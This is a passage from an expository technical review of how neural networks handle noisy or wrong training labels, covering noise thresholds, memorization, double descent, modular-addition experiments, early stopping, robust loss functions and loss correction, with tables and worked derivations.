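| CIFAR-10 | 101-layer residual network | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | about 85% |
| ImageNet | 18-layer residual network | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | about 70% (top-5) |

For the ImageNet figure, an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the network's five most probable. In the MNIST run, the correct label was only one percentage point more common than each wrong label, so the noise rate was just below the threshold.

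Larger networks were more robust to label noise, even though they have more room to memorize errors. On MNIST with α at 100, a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only 40% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the 101-layer network lost accuracy more slowly as noise increased than networks with four or six layers did.

Rolnick and colleagues then tested uneven errors. They fixed α at 20 on MNIST and gradually raised the frequency of one wrong label for each class until it equaled that of the correct label, with the other wrong labels scaled in between. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two frequencies were nearly equal. Favoring a random wrong label did only slightly more harm than favoring one that networks often confuse with the correct class.

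### What the noise costs

Cross-entropy training changes a network's outputs in proportion to the difference between the given label and the current prediction. Before training, a network gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K. Random labels then push equally hard towards every class, and over a large batch these pushes cancel out. The correct labels all push the same way, but with α random labels for every correct one, they make up only 1/(1 + α) of the batch. The average step therefore keeps the right direction but is divided by 1 + α. Later in training, the random labels pull the predictions back towards 1/K for every class, which lowers the network's confidence without favoring any wrong answer.

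In a small batch, the gradients from randomly labelled examples don't fully cancel, and what remains can outweigh the gradient from the correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues describe this as a reduction in the effective batch size. They trained a two-layer network on MNIST with batches of 32 to 256 examples, and larger batches gave better accuracy under noise. They also simulated an infinite batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect on the loss, and accuracy no longer fell as the proportion of random labels rose.

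Label noise also lowers the best learning rate, as smaller batches generally do. For a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate with clean labels was 1, but training at that rate became unstable once Rolnick and colleagues added noise. A developer who keeps the learning rate tuned on clean data could therefore blame the labels for damage caused by the learning rate.

Noise also raises the number of correct labels a network needs. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correctly labeled images when α was 10 and about 10,000 when α was 50. The full training set, including the randomly labeled images, grew from 22,000 examples to 510,000. Across the range they tested, the number of correctly labeled images needed grew slightly more than proportionally with α.

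A bound from Zhu and colleagues gives nearly the same growth. In the worst case, the error above the achievable minimum scales as

(1/κ)√(1/n),

where n is the number of noisy examples and κ measures how far noise shrinks the gap between the correct class and its closest rival. In Rolnick and colleagues' design, κ is 1/(1 + α). Keeping the error constant therefore requires n to grow as (1 + α)². Since only one example in every 1 + α is clean by design, the number of clean examples has to grow as 1 + α. Going from α = 10 to α = 50 multiplies that by 4.6, and the experiment found a factor of about five.

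*Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives the classical bound for two classes with noise rate η, in which the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². Compared with clean data, this means 2.8 times as many labels at 20% noise, 25 times as many at 40%, and 100 times as many at 45%. A noise rate below the threshold can therefore still be too high for the data available.

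### Where the cancellation fails

The threshold is lower when the errors are concentrated in a few wrong classes. If the errors are spread evenly over s wrong classes, each of those classes has probability ε/s, and the correct label is the most probable only while ε < s/(s + 1). Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. The table gives their results with CleanLab, a method that removes suspected errors before training.

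| Wrong classes per true class | Threshold | Accuracy at 40% noise | At 60% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83.4% | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 67% | 86.3% | 73.1% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 83% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 50.7% |

Accuracy collapses once the noise rate passes the threshold. In the last row, it has already dropped at 80% noise, just below the 83% threshold. An accuracy of 4.5% is worse than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, because the network has learned the false label as the right answer. Drory and colleagues saw the same reversal at 50% noise when all mislabelled examples of a class had the same wrong label.

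Errors can also outnumber correct labels in one region of the data even when the overall noise rate is low. Drory and colleagues grouped the images of each MNIST digit by appearance and gave every image in one group the same wrong label. With about 20% of the labels wrong, accuracy was about 80%, compared with nearly 100% when the same share of errors was spread at random. The networks misclassified new digits that resembled the relabeled group, because no image in that group had a correct label, and classified the rest correctly. An annotator who consistently labels poodles as cats would have the same effect.

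Oyen and colleagues used artificial data with known class probabilities to find where label errors do the most damage. Accuracy fell most when they gave the clearest examples of each class the label of the next most likely class, and the drop was significant at noise rates of only 10 to 20%. On CIFAR-10, they made the errors depend on each image's appearance in a milder way. At 20% noise, this lowered accuracy by at most two points more than class-dependent noise did for any of the four noise-handling methods they tested. At 40% noise with two wrong classes, one method, MixUp, reached 78.3% accuracy, compared with 86.3% under class-dependent noise.

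### Pretrained models

Most of these experiments trained networks from scratch. A pretrained model has already learned useful features from other data, so it only has to learn from the noisy labels which features go with which class. Zhu and colleagues took DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels, left it unchanged, and trained a linear classifier on its outputs with no correction for noise. With the human labels of CIFAR-10N, this classifier scored 98.7% on the majority-vote set and 95.7% on the worst set, compared with 87.8% and 77.7% for ordinary training from scratch.

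This result needs explaining because human errors are not independent. Zhu and colleagues estimate that in the worst set, a wrong label is more likely than the true one for at most about 4% of images. The errors cluster, but seldom tightly enough to outnumber the correct labels. The estimate comes from the same kind of linear classifier, so it isn't an independent check.

Pretrained language models give less regular results. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes training three models to classify reviews as positive or negative with some labels flipped. The models scored between 91% and 95% with clean labels, and all three stayed above 90% with 20% of the labels flipped. At 40%, still below the two-class threshold, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters scored 85.1%, GPT-2 75.5% and Qwen2, with half a billion parameters, 57.7%. Training at this noise rate requires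 25 times as many examples as training with clean labels, which may account for much of the drop. The scores are also erratic, since Llama-2 did better with 30% of labels flipped than with none.

The same models also learned to translate from English to French from data in which unrelated sentences replaced some of the reference translations. Such errors almost never match, and at 40% noise Llama-2 and Qwen2 lost only about two points on a standard translation score. But having many possible wrong answers is not enough to protect a model. When random answers replaced the correct ones in a reading-comprehension task, Qwen2's score fell from 68.0 to 49.7.

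Random text in pretraining does much less damage. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models of GPT-2's size on web text mixed with strings of random tokens. When these strings made up 20% of the data, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. This resembles Rolnick and colleagues' finding that randomly labeled images of static do no noticeable harm to an image classifier. Gibberish never follows the same words as real text, so unlike a false sentence about a real subject, it doesn't compete with the right continuation.

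Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how much wrong labels reduce accuracy when data are scarce. They fine-tuned a pretrained model with 395 million parameters to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a message, using 2,818 examples written by a language model. Accuracy was 86.9% with clean labels, 86.7% with 10% symmetric noise, 83.5% with 20% and 78.1% with 40%. With half as many examples, 20% noise lowered accuracy by 5.6 points instead of 3.4. Most of these figures come from single training runs.

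At 20% noise, the full set contained 2,270 correct examples but trained the model only about as well as 1,100 clean ones. A clean set of 2,108 examples had given 87.0%, so removing the mislabelled examples would have lowered the score by almost nothing, while training on them lowered it by 3.4 points. In a dataset this small, independent errors only partly cancel out.

When Khan and Misri instead assigned all the errors for each correct option to the wrong option the model most often confused with it, 20% noise caused a 7.4-point drop, and the full set was as useful as about 455 clean examples. The correct label still outnumbered the wrong one four to one. Khan and Misri didn't test assigning all the errors to a single randomly chosen wrong option, so the extra damage could come from the errors being concentrated on one option or from the two options being easy to confuse.

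## How a network memorizes wrong labels and still learns the rule

Independent errors cancel out when a network averages over many labels. But a large network that trains for long enough can fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, without averaging. Such a network often still classifies new examples well.

Zhang and colleagues found that their networks could memorize fully random CIFAR-10 labels with no change to the learning rate and only a small multiple of the usual training time. On ImageNet, a larger network reproduced 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labeling of n examples, where d is the number of values that describe each example. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 parameters, and the network in their main experiment had 1.6 million.

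The same network still fit the random labels perfectly when trained with weight decay, a standard guard against overfitting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Weight decay did prevent AlexNet, an older design, from doing so. When the labels were true, the first network learned the classes, even though it could have memorized every image. When only some labels were random, it memorized the wrong ones and still beat chance on the test set.

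### Double descent

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) proposed that test error follows a curve called double descent as a model grows. The error falls, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit all its training examples, and falls again beyond it. Classical statistics instead predicts that a model large enough to fit the noise in its data will perform badly on new data.

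A small invented example shows why models do worst at the threshold. Suppose the true value is 0 everywhere, and the data are a correct measurement of 0 at x = 1 and a mistaken measurement of 1 at x = 1.1. A horizontal line can't fit both points, so it settles at 0.5 and is slightly wrong everywhere. A sloping line can just fit both, but only with a slope of 10, so it predicts 20 at x = 3. A more flexible curve can pass through the bad point with a small local bump and stay near 0 elsewhere.

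*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) gives the same intuition for neural networks. At the threshold, effectively only one setting of the parameters fits the data, and forcing it to fit wrong labels ruins its predictions elsewhere. Larger networks have many settings that fit, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels without much harm to other predictions. Theory supports this account for linear models, but Nakkiran and colleagues call the mechanism in deep networks an open question.

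They trained image classifiers of many widths for up to 4,000 passes through the data, with up to 20% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. More label noise made the peak in test error higher and moved it towards larger networks. Without added noise, test error only plateaued near the threshold on CIFAR-10 but still peaked on CIFAR-100. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) found a very small peak on MNIST even with the original labels, and suggested that the few errors already in the dataset cause it.

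*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) examined how networks of different sizes respond to training images and slightly altered copies of them. Small networks fitted mostly correct labels and almost none of the wrong ones. Networks close to the minimum size needed to fit every label fitted both, but their loss rose steeply when the images changed slightly. Large networks also fitted both, and gave the same answers for the altered copies. In large networks, a memorized wrong label therefore also affects near-copies of its image, but few test images are that close to a training image.

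Whether a network can fit its training data depends on its size, how it is trained and how much data there is. Nakkiran and colleagues define effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Longer training raises it, and stronger regularization (limits on fitting the training data, such as weight decay) lowers it. Adding data can also push a network back towards the threshold. In one translation experiment, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 sentence pairs made models of some sizes worse.

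*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers, possibly because early stopping and other regularization suppress it. A language model in pretraining may also never reach the threshold for double descent, because its training text contains far more information than it can memorize.

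Umar and colleagues studied which parts of a network are affected by wrong labels. They compared networks by checking whether images that lie close together in one network's internal representation also lie close together in another's. In large networks, moderate label noise left the hidden layers almost equivalent to those of networks trained on clean labels and mainly affected the outputs just before the final probabilities. A large network can therefore learn good features and still attach wrong labels to particular images at its output.

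Memorizing wrong labels requires features detailed enough to pick out individual images. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) attached an extra output layer to a vision transformer while it learned ImageNet from the usual labels. The extra layer had to predict a fixed random label for each image, and its training did not alter the rest of the network. It predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. An extra layer near the input got almost none right, so this detail becomes usable only deep in the network. Penalizing the network for carrying this detail raised test accuracy by 1.5 points on ImageNet but lowered it for a different network on CIFAR-100, so memorizing details of individual images is not always harmful.

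### Four outcomes in modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. With p = 97, 60 + 50 gives 13. Because this rule is known, it is easier to find inside a network than the rule that separates cats from dogs, which nobody can write down.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons on this task. They used some of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing, and replaced a fraction of the training answers with random ones.

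A network that has learned the rule has weights that rise and fall like cosine waves across the 97 numbers. In a wide network of N such neurons, the score for a candidate answer q is approximately

f_q(m, n) = (1/N) Σ cos(2πσ_k(m + n − q)/p),

where σ_k is the frequency of neuron k and the sum runs over all the neurons. When q is the correct answer, every cosine equals 1 and so does the score. For any other q, the waves are out of step and the sum is close to zero.

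Doshi and colleagues found four main outcomes, which they define by accuracy on the test set and on the training labels, including the wrong ones.

| Outcome | New sums | Wrong training answers |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | At least 90% correct | Nearly all reproduced |
| Partial inversion | At least 90% correct | Some reproduced, the rest corrected |
| Full inversion | At least 90% correct | Almost none reproduced |
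| Pure memorization | Under 90% correct, often near chance | Nearly all reproduced |

"Inversion" means that test accuracy exceeds training accuracy, the reverse of the usual order. It happens because the network gives the true sum for training pairs with wrong labels, and these correct answers count as errors on the training set. The cut-offs for training accuracy separate the outcomes cleanly only when more than 15% of the labels are corrupted. At lower rates, a network can score above 90% on the training labels without memorizing any of the wrong ones.

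The outcome depends partly on the strength of weight decay. With half of all pairs in the training set and 35% of their answers corrupted, a network without weight decay showed coexistence. A weight decay of 5 produced partial inversion. At 15, the network reached full inversion, with 100% accuracy on new sums and about 65% on the training labels. At 20, it also reached full inversion, but its weights then shrank towards zero and it lost the rule too. Pure memorization occurred when there was too little data or too much corruption. Weight decay reduced how much data the network needed to learn the rule.

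Doshi and colleagues measured how closely each neuron's weights follow a single wave. They used the inverse participation ratio, which is the sum of the fourth powers of the frequencies' strengths, divided by the square of the sum of their squares. The ratio is high when one frequency dominates and low when many are mixed. In networks that had both memorized the wrong labels and learned the rule, the neurons fell into a high-ratio group and a low-ratio group. Removing the neurons with the lowest ratios first made the network forget the wrong answers while it kept its accuracy on new sums. Removing those with the highest ratios first had the opposite effect.

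Weight decay turned most of the memorizing neurons into wave-like ones. This is probably because a wave-like neuron helps with thousands of sums, while the weights that store one wrong answer help with only that sum and so reduce the loss less for the same penalty. In these runs, the network first reached high accuracy on both the training and test sets. It then stopped giving the wrong answers it had memorized, and training accuracy fell suddenly to the share of training labels that were correct. The same pattern appeared in a one-layer transformer and a three-layer network, and both needed weight decay to reach full inversion.

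### A rule hidden under memorized answers

A network can learn the rule and still have low test accuracy. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 and corrupted up to 80% of the training answers. The training set contained half of all pairs, so at 80% noise only about 1,280 of some 6,400 training sums had correct answers. This noise rate is still below the symmetric-noise threshold of 99.1% for 113 classes. Each sum had a 20% chance of being labeled with the correct answer and about a 0.7% chance of being labeled with any given wrong one.

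Networks wide enough to memorize all the wrong answers did poorly on new sums at this noise rate. Liu and Lu then filtered the trained weights. They split each neuron's output weights into waves of different frequencies and kept only the strongest of those frequencies in both its input and output weights. The filtered network answered new sums almost perfectly. A network built from the discarded frequencies still reproduced many of the wrong training answers but did poorly on new sums. The original network had learned the rule, but the memorized answers masked it in the output.

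The filter forces every neuron into the wave shape of the known solution, but it does not supply the rule itself. To add numbers, the network also needs the starting points of the two input waves to add up to the starting point of the output wave, and the filter does not impose this relation. Liu and Lu found that the trained weights satisfied it approximately, and less exactly as noise increased. Replacing the networks' activation function (the simple formula each neuron applies to its input) with a quadratic one after training also preserved or improved accuracy on new sums and weakened memorization.

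Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in a transformer's final layer. Its accuracy on new sums rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, and the share of wrong training answers it reproduced fell from 100% to 36.8%. The smaller gain may mean that filtering one layer leaves much of the memorization in place.

Removing whole neurons helped far less than filtering. Liu and Lu conclude that each neuron in their networks mixes parts of the rule with parts of the memorized answers. Doshi and colleagues found a clean separation, perhaps because their networks used a quadratic activation function, while most of Liu and Lu's used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Filtering works only when someone already knows the rule's form, so it can't yet recover hidden knowledge from an ordinary classifier.

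They also found double descent. Once networks were wide enough to fit every label, widening them further improved accuracy. Stronger weight decay increased the size needed to fit every label. One design could not memorize all the errors at any width because it gave both inputs the same weights. It had to give the same answer to 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, even when the training data had different wrong answers for them.

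### Memorized errors that depend on correct reasoning

*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) followed the process step by step in small transformers trained from scratch. One task was adding two numbers between 1,000 and 4,999. Of the 40,000 training sums, 5% had a random wrong answer in which every digit differed from the correct one, so that partly correct addition could not produce it.

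The model learned the correct answers first, even for the mislabeled sums. For example, the training data gave 7143 as the answer to 3012 + 2473 and never showed the correct answer, 5485. By step 4,000, the model predicted the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabeled sums. After step 5,000, it began to predict the wrong labels instead. By the end of training, at step 12,000, it reproduced almost every wrong answer in the training set but was still almost perfectly accurate on new sums.

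Du and colleagues focused on the first digit because it largely determines which answer the model gives. When they supplied the correct first digit for a problem whose wrong answer the model had memorized, the model usually completed the sum correctly.

Du and colleagues then looked for the correct answer inside the trained model. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which answer the model would give if it stopped there. In the third of four layers, this gave the correct digit for about 50% of the mislabeled sums and the memorized digit for about 10%. In the last layer, it gave the correct digit for about 0% and the memorized digit for about 100%. The model apparently computed much of the true sum and then overwrote it. They also trained a network with the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, from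 scratch on this task, and it showed the same two stages.

The overwriting relies on small changes to neurons that already help with addition. One neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The training data gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Memorizing that error cut the neuron's activity on this sum from 2.07 to 0.18 but left its overall pattern much the same. When Du and colleagues replaced the neurons' activity in the higher layers with values from an earlier copy of the model, memorization dropped sharply and accuracy on new sums stayed high.

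One experiment tested whether memorizing wrong labels depends on the model's reasoning, using a task with an identifiable middle step. A model learned facts such as "Adam's mentor is Drew" and "Drew has a crush on Helen", then answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Some training questions had a wrong name as the answer. The model must first identify Drew to answer correctly, but it could in principle repeat a memorized wrong name without that step.

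Du and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect the middle person in the model's internal activity, then erased the signals the classifiers used. This substantially lowered the probability of the memorized wrong answers, and lowered the probability of correct answers to new questions even more. The memorized answers therefore depended partly on a reasoning step they did not logically need. Disabling important attention heads (the parts that move information between words) also weakened memorization, but less than it weakened correct reasoning. That result fits a memory spread over several parts of the input better than a lookup table.

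Memorizing a few errors may do little harm because the model keeps its existing method and adjusts it only for particular inputs. However, Du and colleagues tested noise rates of only 2% to 10%, and they expect generalization to collapse eventually as the rate rises.

### Does the network learn the rule or the errors first?

Du and colleagues' addition model clearly learned the rule before it memorized the errors. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) had already found this order in image classifiers in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They randomized 20% to 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean validation images (held-out images used to monitor training) peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then declined as the networks fitted the wrong ones. Over the same period, tiny changes to an image became much more likely to change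 the prediction, a sign that the networks were drawing more complicated boundaries between classes.

According to the usual explanation, given in the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), the gradients from wrong labels largely cancel out early in training, so the network first learns the patterns that examples of a class share. After that, the wrong labels account for much of the remaining loss.

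Liu and Lu report the opposite order in their modular addition experiments, where accuracy on wrong training labels rose before accuracy on correct ones. This happened in both small and large networks and with four optimizers (rules for turning gradients into training steps). The difference was larger at lower noise rates.

| Study | Task | Examples per step | Learned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arpit and colleagues | Image classification | A random batch | The rule |
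| Du and colleagues | Four-digit addition | 2,048 of 40,000 | The rule |
| Liu and Lu | Addition modulo 113 | All of about 6,400 | Wrong labels |

Liu and Lu attribute their result to full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole training set. Let g_c be the total gradient from the n_c correctly labeled examples and g_n the total from the n_n mislabeled ones. For a small step, the loss per example falls at rates proportional to

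s_c = g_c · (g_c + g_n)/n_c for correct labels, and
s_n = g_n · (g_c + g_n)/n_n for wrong labels.

They found that, at the start of training, the two gradients partly opposed each other, but both rates were positive and s_n was larger than s_c. As an invented example, suppose there are 95 correct and 5 wrong labels, with g_c · g_c = 100, g_n · g_n = 20 and g_c · g_n = −5. Then s_c is 95/95 = 1 and s_n is 15/5 = 3, so the fit to each wrong label improves, on average, three times as fast as the fit to each correct one. Dividing by a small n_n raises s_n, but a smaller set of examples usually has a smaller total gradient too, so the small number of wrong labels can't by itself explain why s_n was larger.

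In full-batch training, the same wrong labels contribute to every step, so progress towards memorizing them accumulates. With small batches, each step contains different wrong labels, and a change that helps the network memorize one rarely helps it memorize another. Liu and Lu therefore expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches. Consistent with this, Doshi and colleagues found that smaller batches made their networks correct more of the wrong answers, even without weight decay. A direct test would change only the batch size on a single task and record which labels the network learned first.

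The tasks also differ in how soon a rule becomes useful. In ordinary addition, the first digits of the two numbers already give a good guess at the first digit of the sum. In modular addition, a partial calculation like this helps little. Networks trained on it often show grokking, meaning they fit the whole training set long before they do well on new examples. Liu and Lu observed grokking with noisy labels too, so early in training their networks were memorizing both correct and wrong answers, and they memorized the wrong ones slightly faster. This does not contradict the finding that image classifiers learn a useful rule before they memorize exceptions.

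Liu and Lu also report the effect on MNIST, but chance can account for those figures. With 5% of the labels wrong, their network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after one full-batch training step. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, point out that a network will match some wrong labels even if it has memorized none. If it predicts the true class 2.86% of the time and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes, it should match 97.14/9 = 10.8% of them by chance. After the second step, accuracy on correct labels was 46.29%, so the network should match 6.0% of the wrong labels by chance, and Liu and Lu measured 6.47%. The figures at 20% noise fit chance even more closely.

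Chance matters much less in modular addition, where a guess matches a given wrong label less than 1% of the time and the networks went on to memorize nearly all the wrong labels. The evidence that networks can memorize wrong labels first is therefore good for full-batch training on modular addition but weak for images.

### When early stopping helps

Early stopping means ending training when accuracy on a clean validation set peaks. It works well when the network learns the rule before it memorizes the errors. If Du and colleagues had stopped training their addition model between steps 4,000 and 5,000, it would have given the correct first digit for almost every sum, including the 2,000 mislabeled ones. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* describes a similar period in BERT, an older language model. When fine-tuned to find names in text, BERT went through phases of fitting,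 settling and memorization. Many training methods for noisy labels use this period before memorization.

Networks trained on modular addition can grok, meaning that they begin to generalize long after their training accuracy levels off. A developer who stopped training as soon as it leveled off would conclude that the network had only memorized. Liu and Lu therefore trained for 200,000 steps, and some of their networks were still improving late in training.

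Early stopping doesn't always help, even for image classifiers. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a large network's test error can show double descent during training, in which it falls, rises as the network begins to fit the wrong labels, then falls again. With 10% label noise, the error sometimes ended below its first minimum. Networks that could barely fit their data by the end of training did best when stopped early, while small networks kept improving throughout. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that early stopping helps only in a fairly narrow range around the interpolation threshold.

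*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) also covers photographs of cats and dogs. The training set had 5,600 correct labels and 1,400 random ones, about half of which would be right by chance. At the two larger network sizes tested, the deeper networks reached their lowest average test error only after they had fitted all the random labels. For large networks, training past the first peak in validation accuracy and keeping the best saved copy is therefore safer than stopping as soon as accuracy falls.

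Choosing when to stop training is harder without clean validation labels. Baygorrea and Gomes tested a signal that needs no labels and peaks when a network's predictions are, on average, partway between uniform and certain. On MNIST with uniformly spread label errors, the signal peaked before memorization began at noise rates up to 40%, and stopping there worked about as well as established rules. At 60% and above, it peaked during memorization, and stopping there lost much more accuracy.

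The signal also failed when the errors followed a pattern. Under pair-flip noise, which replaces a digit's label with the next digit up, the signal peaked within the first two passes through the data, and other stopping rules did better. The experiments on learning order by Arpit, by Du, and by Liu and Lu all used random errors, which a network can fit only one at a time. Errors that follow a pattern form a false rule that the network can learn in the same way as the true one, so stopping early does not guarantee that it learns only the true rule.

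## Training methods that resist wrong labels

Early stopping limits memorization but doesn't change what a network learns from each example. Other methods replace the loss function, correct it using estimated error rates, or choose which examples and labels to train on. Each needs an assumption about the errors, because no one can tell from the labels alone which are wrong.

### Robust losses

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to examples where the network assigns a low probability, p, to the recorded label. The slope of the loss, −ln p, is −1/p, so a small increase in p lowers the loss 90 times as much at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.9. With correct labels, this usefully concentrates training on examples the network still gets wrong. But once a network can recognize trucks, a truck labeled "ship" has one of the lowest values of p in the dataset, so cross-entropy gives some of the most weight to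 fitting that wrong label.

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a loss tolerates symmetric noise if its values for all K possible labels always add up to the same constant C. Suppose an image's true label is y and the noise rate is ε. The losses for the other labels add up to C − L(y), and each of those labels has probability ε/(K − 1), so the expected loss is

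(1 − ε)L(y) + ε(C − L(y))/(K − 1) = εC/(K − 1) + (1 − Kε/(K − 1))L(y).

The first term on the right is the same for every network. The bracket is positive when ε is below (K − 1)/K, the usual threshold for symmetric noise, so below that threshold the network with the lowest expected loss on clean labels also has the lowest expected loss on noisy ones.

Absolute error meets this condition. It adds up the gaps between the network's probabilities and a target of 1 for the recorded label and 0 for every other label. The result is 2 − 2p, where p is the probability the network gives the recorded label. If each of the K labels is treated as the recorded one in turn, the errors always add up to 2K − 2. The same sum for cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of any label approaches zero.

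Cross-entropy has the same threshold as absolute error when data are unlimited, but the two losses lead to different probabilities. In the earlier example of one input with 60 A labels and 40 B labels, let p be the probability of A. The total absolute error is 60(2 − 2p) + 40 × 2p = 120 − 40p, which is lowest at p = 1. The best fit therefore gives A all the probability, instead of matching the label frequencies as cross-entropy does. This is right if the B labels are mistakes but wrong if the input is ambiguous.

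In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, 60% symmetric noise on MNIST reduced accuracy to 58.9% with cross-entropy but only to 98.0% with absolute error. On CIFAR-10, both losses gave 78.1% with clean labels, and the same noise reduced accuracy to 30.8% with cross-entropy and 53.3% with absolute error. Accuracy with absolute error still fell by about 25 points on CIFAR-10 because the proof that it tolerates noise concerns the lowest expected loss, which training on a limited set of images doesn't reach.

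The guarantee is weaker for uneven noise. If the noise depends on the class, the guarantee requires that the correct label be the most common one for every class and that some network can reach zero loss on clean data. If the noise rate varies between images but the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, the final clean loss is at most the best achievable loss divided by 1 − Kε/(K − 1), where ε is now the highest noise rate of any image. With ten classes, this limit is 1.8 times the best loss at a maximum rate of 40%, and nine times at 80%.

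### Slower learning of hard examples

Absolute error can fail on difficult tasks even when every label is correct. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) trained a residual network on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. Its best accuracy with absolute error was 38.29% in 2,000 passes through the data, while it reached 39.92% with cross-entropy after seven passes.

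Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise called generalized cross-entropy:

(1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes −ln p, which is cross-entropy. At q = 1, it is 1 − p, which is half the absolute error. In the example of 60 A labels and 40 B labels, the best fit at q = 0.7 gives A a probability of 0.79, compared with 0.6 for cross-entropy and 1 for absolute error.

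A network computes a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. The table shows how strongly one example pushes up the score of its recorded label. If p is the probability the network gives that label, the push is 1 − p for cross-entropy, p^q(1 − p) for generalized cross-entropy with parameter q, and p(1 − p) for half the absolute error.

| Probability of the recorded label | Cross-entropy | Generalized, q = 0.7 | Half the absolute error |
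|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.09 |

At the start of training on 100 classes, the network gives every label a probability of about 0.01, so the gradient is about a hundredth as large with absolute error as with cross-entropy. A higher learning rate could make up for this, but not for the imbalance between examples that follows. Under absolute error, an example whose label has a probability of 0.5 produces a gradient 25 times as large as one at 0.01. The network therefore learns little from mislabeled images, and equally little from hard images with correct labels.

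A truncated version of generalized cross-entropy ignores any example if the model assigns its recorded label a probability below a cutoff, which Zhang and Sabuncu set at 0.5. Early in training, almost every example is below the cutoff, so they decide which examples to drop only at intervals.

Researchers have since looked for robust losses that are easier to train with. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for converting an ordinary loss into one with a constant sum. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) replaces the constant-sum condition with a looser one. The loss, averaged over the recorded labels, only has to be lowest when the network gives all its probability to the most common label.

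*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) combines two loss components. The first takes the loss for the recorded label and subtracts a multiple of the losses for the other labels. If it subtracts their average, the component's values sum to zero over all labels, which meets the constant-sum condition. The second compares the recorded label with each alternative in turn, using only the probabilities of those two classes. Hu and Ma suspect that memorizing wrong labels also raises the probabilities of unrelated classes, which this second component penalizes.

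### Correcting the loss for a known noise rate

If the noise rate is known, a different approach can make the average loss on noisy labels equal the loss on clean ones. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and each label has a probability e of being flipped. Let L(A) and L(B) be the ordinary losses for the two labels, given the network's current prediction. The corrected losses M(A) and M(B) must average out to the ordinary loss for the true label:

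(1 − e)M(A) + eM(B) = L(A) if the true label is A, and
eM(A) + (1 − e)M(B) = L(B) if it is B.

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtracting, eliminates M(B). Since (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, the result is

M(A) = [(1 − e)L(A) − eL(B)]/(1 − 2e),

and M(B) is the same with A and B exchanged. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a more general version in which each class has its own flip rate.

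Suppose 20% of labels are flipped and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9. The ordinary loss is 0.105 if the recorded label is correct and 2.303 if it is wrong. The corrected losses are −0.627 and 3.035. Their weighted average is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, which equals the ordinary loss for the correct label.

The correction is right on average but makes the loss for each example more variable. Its variance is

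e(1 − e)(L(A) − L(B))²/(1 − 2e)².

The factor multiplying the squared difference is 0.44 at 20% noise, 6 at 40%, 25 at 45% and 625 at 49%. At 50%, the formula divides by zero because the labels carry no information about the true class. Similar corrections exist for flipped preference judgments and faulty rewards.

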